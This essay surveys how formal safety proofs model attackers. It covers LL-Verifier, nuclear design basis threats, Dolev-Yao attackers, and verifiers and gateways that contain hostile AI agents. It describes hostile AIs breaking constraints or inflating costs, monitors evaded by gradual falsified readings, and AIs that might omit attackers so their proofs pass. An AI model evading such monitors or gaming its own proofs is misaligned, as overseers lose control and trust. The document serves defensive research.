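An AI can write a detailed attacker model if someone tells it whom to distrust. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) presents LL-Verifier, a tool for internet-connected household devices. It takes a plain-language description of how a device, its owner and the manufacturer's server interact, along with a security goal and a threat model that lists the trusted parties. Language models translate these inputs into formal rules, and a conventional verifier searches for a sequence of events that violates the goal.

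The tool marks each rule as certain or optional, depending on whether the party it concerns is trustworthy. Suppose the description of a smart lock includes the rule that a departing tenant removes the lock from their account. If tenants count as trustworthy in the threat model, every run includes the removal. If they don't, the verifier also examines runs in which the tenant keeps access and unlocks the door a month later.

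The tool found 35 flaws in 27 devices. Thirty were new, and the researchers confirmed each new flaw by attacking a real device. Fourteen manufacturers have acknowledged flaws and are preparing fixes. This is good evidence that language models can do the laborious part of modelling attackers. But Fang and colleagues decided which parties to distrust, and if they had listed the tenant as trusted, the tool would have written a model in which tenants always behave.

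Limiting the threat model is reasonable, because a verifier that has to consider every imaginable action may never finish, or may bury the important results among attacks that nobody cares about. But an author who wants a proof to pass can give the same reason for leaving out attacks that would make it fail.

No published study appears to have measured how often AIs leave attackers out of the environment models they write when nobody tells them whom to include. The existing figures concern whether a formal statement matches a text or a program, but a model can match a program exactly and still contain only well-behaved users. Researchers could give language models descriptions of systems that attackers have already broken, then check whether the real attack is possible in the environment models they write. It would also be worth testing whether omissions are more frequent when the same AI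 has to complete the proof.

### Nuclear plants and the attackers they must repel

Regulated companies had an incentive to leave threats out of safety models long before AI did. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat for nuclear power plants, which works like an environment model for armed attacks. It specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of any vehicle bomb. Each addition can require the plant's owner to pay for more guards or stronger barriers.

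The NRC enlarged this threat in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, to include more attackers, more types of weapon and larger bombs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the process in a 2006 report on nuclear power plants and found it generally logical. The NRC's threat specialists had started from what terrorists had shown they could do. But they changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected to including certain weapons.

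NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The GAO did not establish that this was untrue, but it criticized the process for making it look as if the NRC had gone by what the industry considered feasible to defend against instead of by the threat. Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. Even someone with access to the final document would need to know how it had changed, because a shorter list of weapons looks the same whatever the reason for it.

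The GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's views, so that the threat specialists would not negotiate with the companies. It also wanted explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

That second recommendation separates two easily confused questions, what attackers can do and which attackers the company has to stop. There are good reasons not to require a company to stop every attacker, and US rules exempt plant owners from defending against foreign enemies of the state. But a weapon that guards can't reasonably be expected to resist still exists, and if the threat description leaves it out, people may not notice that nobody is responsible for defending against it. The equivalent for a safety proof would be to keep the attack in the environment model, let the proof fail for it, and list it on the certificate as an exclusion.

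### What the European code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models and requires developers to consider malicious actors. When they analyse how a model could cause large-scale harm, they must consider factors such as how many people might want to misuse it, how capable those people are and what motivates them. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Developers must also state which kinds of attacker, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop.

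A risk assessment that includes no attackers would therefore not satisfy the code. But the code does not require formal proofs, so it has no rules for their environment models. A developer could comply with the code in its general risk assessment and still publish a proof that covers only ordinary users.

The developer also writes the first version of the assessment. The developer sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information but doesn't have to approve the model before release. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer has looked for qualified ones and found none. The AI Office and the evaluators can object if the assessment assumes too weak an attacker, but an attacker it leaves out is harder to notice, just as the cargo-ship analysts overlooked a 4G connection that was missing from their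 diagram.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can find out how much a proof depends on an assumption without knowing why the author made it. A good first step is to list everyone who can affect the system or would gain from its failure, and write down what each of them can do in the model. For the cheaper controller at the level crossing, part of the list might look like this.

| Party | What the model allows | What it leaves out |
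| --- | --- | --- |
| Train driver | Any speed up to 37 metres per second | 37 to 40, which the line permits, and speeding |
| Train company | Nothing | Telling late drivers to speed |
| Vandal | Nothing | Cutting the sensor cable |
| Intruder on the signalling network | Nothing | Replaying an old "line clear" signal |

Software can do part of this. Rocq and Lean, for example, can print the axioms that a theorem depends on. But that list won't show that a model uses one variable for both a train's real position and its reported position, because that is a definition and not an axiom, so somebody has to read the definitions. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on AI-written proofs with ARIA funding, advises reviewing and testing specifications with special care too. There is usually much less to read than the size of a proof suggests. The proofs in OSS-Verify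 typically run to about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to check by hand, whereas the fuzz harness in the stream example is nine lines long.

The auditor can then add one hostile move and run the proof again. If a single train may travel at 40 metres per second, the proof fails because the train can reach the road two seconds before the barriers are down. The manufacturer must explain why no train will ever go that fast, although the failed proof doesn't show that the crossing is dangerous. If an AI repairs the proof where possible, such trials may take hours of computing instead of months of expert work.

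A proof may survive the new move because the system copes with it, or because the move isn't connected to anything in the specification. The auditor needs to find out which, and can do so by adding a move that must break the proof, such as letting someone raise the barriers by hand while a train is passing. If the proof still succeeds, the model or the specification is faulty.

Tests for vacuous proofs also catch some of the weakened statements. Asking the verifier for one example that satisfies all the assumptions would have exposed the theorem about 3^x = 5 immediately. When the assumptions are fine but the conclusion is too weak, it helps to replace the system with an obviously wrong one and check whether the theorem still holds. A compiler stage that turned endless programs into programs that stop would have satisfied the theorem with the budget of zero, showing the auditor that the theorem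 gives no useful guarantee about endless programs.

Storing a copy of the environment model before anyone attempts the proof also helps, as does logging every later change with the failed run that prompted it. Sun and colleagues' experience suggests that a program should enforce this. In the crossing example, the log would show the top speed falling from 40 to 37 on the day the proof failed. But the stored copy doesn't help if the author wrote the narrow model at the start.

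The most thorough check is to have a second party with no stake in the result write another environment model without seeing the first. The verifier then tests the system in both. If the system passes in one and fails in the other, the failed run shows which assumption differs between the two models.

Two authors may still make the same omission. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two copies of one language model are likely to have even more in common. Language models are also unreliable at checking specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which they missed a quarter of the faulty ones. The second author should therefore have a different background from the first, such as breaking into systems for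 a living.

Having someone with the opposite incentive write the environment model would overcorrect. A competitor of the manufacturer could write a model in which the saboteur at the crossing has enough access to defeat any controller, however good, so the proof would fail whatever the manufacturer did.

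## How can attackers and rivals be modelled without making every proof fail?

A saboteur who can do anything at the level crossing can lift the barriers by hand in front of a train, and no controller can prevent that. A proof can succeed only if the environment model limits the opponent, and that limit is an assumption that a stronger opponent could break. Modellers can limit the keys an attacker holds, the software functions an attacker can call, the number of attempts, or the goals the other party pursues. Some limits are more plausible than others. A vandal probably can't guess a 128-bit key, but may well keep trying after three failures.

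### An attacker who controls the network

Security researchers often assume that the attacker controls the whole network but can't break the cryptography. They call this the Dolev–Yao attacker, after the two computer scientists who proposed it. Lowe's intruder in the Needham–Schroeder protocol was one. Let K be the set of messages and keys the attacker already has, and let DY(K) be everything the attacker can make from K by joining messages, taking them apart, and encrypting, decrypting or authenticating them with the keys in K. The attacker may send anything in DY(K) to anyone at any time. On the village grid, an attacker who has an old meter reading can send it again, but can't attach a valid code to a new reading without the meter's key.

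This attacker can choose from infinitely many messages, but proofs can still succeed because honest machines can reject messages. In *Protocols to Code*, Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues (2024) verified a router for SCION, a redesigned internet architecture that 14 major internet providers offer and that Swiss banks use to settle payments. A SCION sender picks a path made of segments that the networks along the way have authorised, and the packet carries authentication codes to show that authorisation. In the model, attackers can listen in, inject packets anywhere, work together, and hold the secret keys of some of the networks.

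Pereira and colleagues proved that packets still travel only along authorised segments, never use the same link twice, and never take certain routes that cost a network money and earn it nothing. The proof covers every possible network layout but excludes attacks that nobody could prevent, such as those that harm only networks whose keys the attackers already hold.

The SCION proofs start with a weak attacker who can only recombine authorised segments, which makes the results about loops and costly routes easier to prove. They then add the cryptography and the full Dolev–Yao attacker, and show that this attacker gains no additional paths. Someone might otherwise join parts of two authorised segments into a path that nobody had approved. SCION prevents this by making each cryptographic code depend on the entire segment, not only on one network's own links.

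They also verified the router's program, about 4,700 lines that a different team had written for speed. They found critical errors in both the protocol and the program that earlier reviews and tests had missed. The work took a lot of manual effort, because automatic protocol checkers couldn't handle paths of unlimited length. The result also assumes perfect cryptography, a secure service for authorising paths, and a correct compiler, operating system and processor. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who persuades the authorising service to approve a bad path.

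The underlying method makes it easier to change the attacker later. *Igloo* (Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two proofs. The first shows that a program sends and receives only what its specification permits, and the second shows that a network of such programs is safe in the modelled environment. If a new threat model adds an attacker but the router's specification can stay the same, only the second proof has to be repeated, and nobody has to look at the 4,700 lines again.

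### Hostile code behind a fixed interface

Sometimes the attacker supplies a program, such as an advertisement on a web page, that runs on the defender's own computer. The defender can't verify a program they haven't seen, but they can limit what it can access. A proof of robust safety shows that a property holds no matter what hostile program is running, provided the program can act only through certain functions.

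*System M* (Jia, Sen and colleagues, 2015) turns this reasoning into a formal rule. If a program can act only by calling functions c₁, …, cₙ, and nothing these functions do violates a property φ, then the program can't violate φ. For example, a program that can only call functions that read the computer's memory can't write to it, however cleverly somebody designed the program.

Jia and colleagues applied the rule to Memoir, a design that protects services such as password managers from attackers who restart them with old data. Such an attacker could make a password manager hand out passwords that its owner had since replaced. Memoir relies on a security chip, and the proof assumes that every program on the machine can reach the chip only through its official commands. The proof also depends on the service keeping a key secret. Jia and colleagues show that the service is the same program,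 character for character, as the one installed at the start, and they assume that the original doesn't leak the key.

The HACMS helicopter contained its hostile camera software in much the same way, and a verified filter similarly contains an AI agent that can act only through it. But the functions have to preserve the property however often the program calls them. If a payment function only rejects amounts above £100, an agent can still spend £1,100 by calling it 11 times. To limit the total, the function has to keep a running sum.

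Robust safety also doesn't require the hostile program to do anything useful. For example, an agent whose goal is an empty battery at the clinic is free to never ask to charge it.

### Games against an opponent with a budget

A stochastic game can represent an attacker as a second player. If the controller chooses action a and the attacker then chooses b, the best probability of staying safe that the controller can guarantee from state s is

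V(s) = max_a min_b Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the possible next states. Replacing the minimum over b with an average over fixed probabilities turns the game back into a Markov decision process.

Suppose the clinic's battery on the village grid needs charging every evening, and the filter forbids charging while the meter's radio link is down. Storm warnings are issued on 10% of evenings. The power line fails on 40% of nights with a warning and 1% of nights without. If the link breaks down for one random evening each winter, the chance that this leaves the clinic without power is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.9%.

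An attacker who can jam the link for one evening will wait for a storm warning. Let A(n) be this attacker's chance of success with n evenings of winter left. A(1) is 4.9%, and after that

A(n) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × A(n − 1).

The chance is 26% with ten evenings left and almost 40% over a winter of 100. The link is down for one evening in both cases, but the clinic is about eight times as likely to lose power when an attacker picks the evening.

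If the battery held enough for two nights, this attacker would achieve nothing. The proof would then succeed, but it would depend on nobody being able to jam the link two evenings in a row. Verifiers handle such budgets by making the number of remaining attacks part of the state, which multiplies the number of states to check. The modeller must also decide what each party can see. Hidden information can make the problem far harder. Even for a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some strategy reaches a goal with a given probability.

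### Sets of probabilities

An attacker may be able to influence the odds without controlling the outcome. A robust decision process, the kind of model that Suilen and colleagues survey, represents this by giving each state and action a set U(s, a) of possible probability distributions. The guaranteed value is

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′).

The usual version lets nature, the imaginary adversary, choose separately for every state and action. This makes the calculation manageable but can be too pessimistic. In the earlier example of the robot in the building with two doors, the left door is blocked with a probability q between 10% and 90%, and the right door is blocked whenever the left one isn't. The robot now has to leave by the left door and return later by the right, and chance decides afresh on each trip which door is blocked. If q is unknown but fixed, the robot succeeds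 with probability (1 − q)q, which is at least 9%. If nature can change q between trips, it picks 90% and then 10%, and the probability of success falls to 1%.

The 9% figure is correct if q depends on something permanent, like the building's layout. If somebody can move the obstacles between trips, the correct figure is 1%. A modeller worried about attackers should use the pessimistic version, even though it exaggerates ordinary uncertainty.

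Sets of probabilities are less suitable for an attacker who can strike only a limited number of times. If an attacker is certain to succeed in jamming the radio link, the set has to include a 100% probability of jamming, and in the worst case the link is then jammed every evening. To limit the attacker to one evening, the modeller has to count the attacks, as in the game.

### Opponents who want something

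If a proof assumes that other road users might do anything, almost no self-driving car can be proved safe. Rational verification avoids this problem by considering only behaviour that serves the other parties' goals.

*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) models the environment as a single player with several goals and assumes the system has committed to its strategy in advance. A run of events is Pareto-optimal if no other possible run achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The verifier checks only the Pareto-optimal runs, and the system must meet its requirement in all of them.

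Suppose a train company has a late train and two goals: to arrive on time and to avoid a fine. If the train speeds, it arrives on time but the company pays a fine. If it obeys the limit, it arrives late without a fine. Neither result is better on both goals, so the verifier checks both behaviours, and the crossing's safety proof fails when the train speeds. Now suppose equipment on the track automatically stops any speeding train. Speeding then leads to a late arrival and a fine, which is worse than obeying the limit, so the verifier can ignore it and the proof succeeds. If nobody checks speeds, speeding achieves both goals and is the only behaviour the verifier examines.

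The proof can therefore depend on how well somebody enforces a rule. It also covers only the listed goals. The model leaves out a saboteur who wants a crash and a driver who has misread the speed limit. Aiyer and colleagues' backup service shows one way to cover such people, since it allows for both self-interested members and a limited number who may do anything.

Treating the surroundings as one player is another weakness. In Bruyère and colleagues' example, a self-driving car crosses a junction with two other cars, and those cars and the traffic lights form one player. But two drivers can each act sensibly and still produce a result that suits neither. A single player pursuing both drivers' goals would avoid that result, so the verifier might never check it.

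Other researchers instead look for Nash equilibria, in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This approach covers such conflicts but can take much longer to compute. For requirements written in the standard language linear temporal logic, the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the problem. Bruyère and colleagues' version needs only polynomial memory, which puts it in the same complexity class as ordinary verification without rational players.

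### Stating how much effort a guarantee withstands

When some attacks will succeed, a failure probability is of little use without the number of attempts it covers. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

Attempts are often not independent, and three systems that look identical on the first attempt can differ greatly by the hundredth.

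| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One of 100 codes opens the lock, and the attacker never repeats a code | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| One copy in 100 has a flaw that always works, and the attacker has one copy | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who reports only the first column leaves out the information a buyer needs most. The whole curve also shows which defences would help. If the first system locks after five attempts, the risk stays below 5%. To keep the same risk with 100 attempts, the developer would have to reduce p from 1% to about 0.05%.

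AI is increasing the number of attempts an attacker can make in a given time. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. A guarantee against "a skilled attacker with one month" therefore covers less and less of what real attackers can do. A guarantee can instead be stated for a fixed number of attempts, which keeps its coverage the same, but attackers will reach that number sooner.

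### Two AI systems with a stated attacker

Some recent designs for AI agents explicitly identify the untrusted party. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, it is the AI that proposes actions. When a verifier rejects a proposal, a trusted but slow solver chooses the action instead.

When the hostile AI in the tests could send its proposals straight to the equipment, it broke a constraint in all 100 battery-management episodes and all 50 power-station scheduling episodes. With the verifier in place, it broke no constraints. The system rejected every proposal and used the solver at each step, so the attack removed all the speed advantage of using an AI.

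However, the attacker could only write proposals. It could not alter the "trusted core" (the verifier, the solver and the part that estimates future costs) or change how the equipment behaves. In the basic model, the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, so no other party can affect it. The experiment is strong evidence that this arrangement can contain a hostile AI, but it did not test forged readings of the battery's charge.

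The system's cost guarantee is weaker than its safety guarantee. One hostile AI proposed only safe actions but made them as expensive as possible, and on the power stations it exceeded the nominal cost limit without causing any violations. Another version of the cost guarantee holds with a stated probability, but it assumes that the system meets situations similar to those used to calibrate it, and an attacker can try to steer it into different ones. The safety guarantee does not rely on that assumption.

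*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses different trusted parts. An AI planner proposes an action, and a gateway allows or denies it under a written contract. A separate effector carries out the permitted actions, and a recorder signs and stores each event. A validator can later check the record and certify that the agent stayed within its contract.

Rhodes and Kang model an attacker who can take over the planner, replay network traffic, try to bypass the gateway and tamper with the record, but can't steal the signing keys of the gateway or the recorder. They also assume that the record includes every action with a lasting effect, which holds if only the effector has the passwords needed to make changes.

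They bound the attacker's chance of getting a certificate for a run that broke the rules by

q_G S_G + q_R S_R + q_H² C + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

S_G and S_R are the chances of forging the gateway's and the recorder's signatures, respectively, and C is the chance of finding two records with the same digital fingerprint. The counts q_G, q_R and q_H are the numbers of signed decisions, signed records and fingerprints, so the first three terms grow with the scale of the attack. The last three terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the agent uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock goes wrong.

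With a billion signed decisions and a forgery chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the first term is below 10⁻²⁰. If one action in 10,000 escapes the record, ε_tc is more than 10¹⁶ times larger and makes up almost the entire total. An attacker would also target ε_tc, because stealing the effector's password is easier than forging a signature. Yet the formula treats ε_tc as a fixed number, however hard the attacker tries. An operator who measured it during a year with few attacks would underestimate the risk. The error rate ε in the guaranteed-safe AI framework has the same problem.

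In the prototype's tests, the validator rejected all 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and all 10,000 attempts to alter the record. Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, point out that this confirms only that the mechanism works, since none of the attempts included a forged signature. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run.

The two systems also provide different guarantees. The speculative-execution verifier checks whether an action is safe in a model of the battery or the power stations. Rhodes and Kang's validator checks whether the agent had permission, and they acknowledge that an agent with a harmful contract can do harm and still receive a valid certificate. For instance, if a contract allowed an agent to send any query to the Medicare portal, a query with hidden instructions for the server might count as permitted.

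### Monitoring the assumptions

The design in Ammann's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme includes run-time checks on whether observations still fit the environment model, similar to the self-driving car's monitors and backup system.

Unlike a corroded sensor, an attacker tries to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor on the village grid raises the alarm if the reading changes by more than 0.1 MW in a minute, because real demand never changes faster. The homes are drawing a steady 8 MW, but an attacker who has rewired the meter lowers the reading by 0.1 MW each minute. After 21 minutes the meter shows 5.9 MW without having triggered the alarm, and the filter allows the battery to charge. The line now carries 11 MW, above its safe limit of 10 MW.

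A second measurement that the attacker can't reach would make this much harder. The grid company could measure the load at its own end of the line, subtract whatever the battery is drawing, and stop the battery from charging if the result differs from the meter's reading by more than 0.3 MW. The attacker can then falsify the reading r(t) only slightly without stopping the charging, so whenever the battery charges,

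|r(t) − d(t)| ≤ 0.3,

where d(t) is the real demand. The engineers can put this limit into the environment model. With fresh readings, they would lower the filter's limit from 6.9 to 6.6 MW, and the line would carry at most 6.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 3 = 10 MW. The proof now covers someone who controls the meter, but not someone who controls both measurements.

The comparison has to happen before the battery starts charging, since an alarm a minute into charging might be too late. Attackers may also set off alarms on purpose, for example to keep the battery empty before a storm. The backup controller therefore needs its own proof that covers an attacker who can switch it on at the worst moment and keep it running.

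### ARIA's programme after its change of direction

When Safeguarded AI turned to cybersecurity, ARIA cancelled the second round of funding for applications to physical systems such as energy networks. The first-round projects will continue to their planned end. The original plan allowed for the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, but ARIA concluded that progress had ruled this out. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack.

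The new call offered £20 million. ARIA planned to fund several "blue teams" to build and verify software, and a single independent "red team" to attack all of it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks. A blue team states its specification and threat model and spends six weeks building and verifying its software. The red team can watch throughout, and then has a week to try to break the result. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and chooses its next target. No organisation can serve on both sides, and the teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

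According to the call, the red team is there because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted parts may fail in use. Red-teaming is a sensible way to find missing attackers, and letting the team see everything makes the test harder to pass. But a week is short for a team that also has to attack several other systems. If a system survives, its developers should report that it withstood one week of attacks by one team.

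The call's examples show how specific a threat model can be. For a verified version of SSH, the software administrators use to control servers remotely, the attacker has no account but may send any bytes. For a system that decides which devices may join a private network, the attacker can alter traffic, try to register an unauthorised device, or take over one legitimate device. The proof would assume that whoever issues the devices' identities is trustworthy, so it would not cover a bribed administrator.

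ARIA also excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers, or use physical side channels (for example, learning a secret from a chip's power consumption). It estimates that the remaining attacks, which rely only on sending data to a computer, cause 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even if ARIA stopped all of these, other defences would still have to address more than half the cost.

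ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, and is still accepting applications from blue teams.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

ARIA argues for starting with software because an attacker on the network can only send bits. A modeller can allow every possible sequence of bits and still prove that the program meets its specification. No one can list every way to attack a bridge or a human body, and researchers disagree about how far proofs can extend beyond software.

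Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can protect people from powerful hostile AI. They say tests miss the rare inputs that attackers look for, while a proof can cover every action available to a stated class of attackers. Omohundro expects AI to translate engineering knowledge into formal rules, so that an AI designing a bridge could prove it had followed them.

Following engineering rules is a weaker guarantee of safety when the designer is hostile. Rules for bridges work well for people who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails, because nobody wrote the rules with such a designer in mind. Omohundro agrees that present engineering standards would not withstand capable attackers and wants much stricter ones, but people have to write those too, and a hostile designer will look for whatever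 they miss.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that certain faults in its code would not make it fail, not that the rover would land safely or even that the computer's transistors would work. Dickson also asks how the owner of a supposedly safe DNA synthesiser would know that it matches the machine in the proof. Checking might require taking it apart.

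Defenders of the approach reply that many of their proposals are much narrower than this criticism suggests. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires a model of only the software and the list, whereas proving that no sequence the machine makes could harm anyone would require a model of the human body. The narrower proof is far more realistic, but an attacker can still order a harmful sequence that isn't on the list.

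OSS-Verify shows that AI can now produce proofs about widely used software in weeks, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that proofs would become easy to obtain. It doesn't address Dickson's main objection, because its environment models describe a processor and an operating system, which people designed to follow written rules.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, prefers direct threat modelling, which means working out who might cause which harm and how, then choosing a defence for each case. At the level crossing, that might lead to a fence around the sensor and a camera on the cable before anyone attempts a proof. A proof that covers attackers requires the same work first, because the environment model needs a list of what they can do. Whether to use a proof or another defence then depends on the threat. The rule that rejects old "line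 clear" signals is software, and a proof of it could cover every message an intruder might send, but the fence may be better value against a vandal with bolt cutters.
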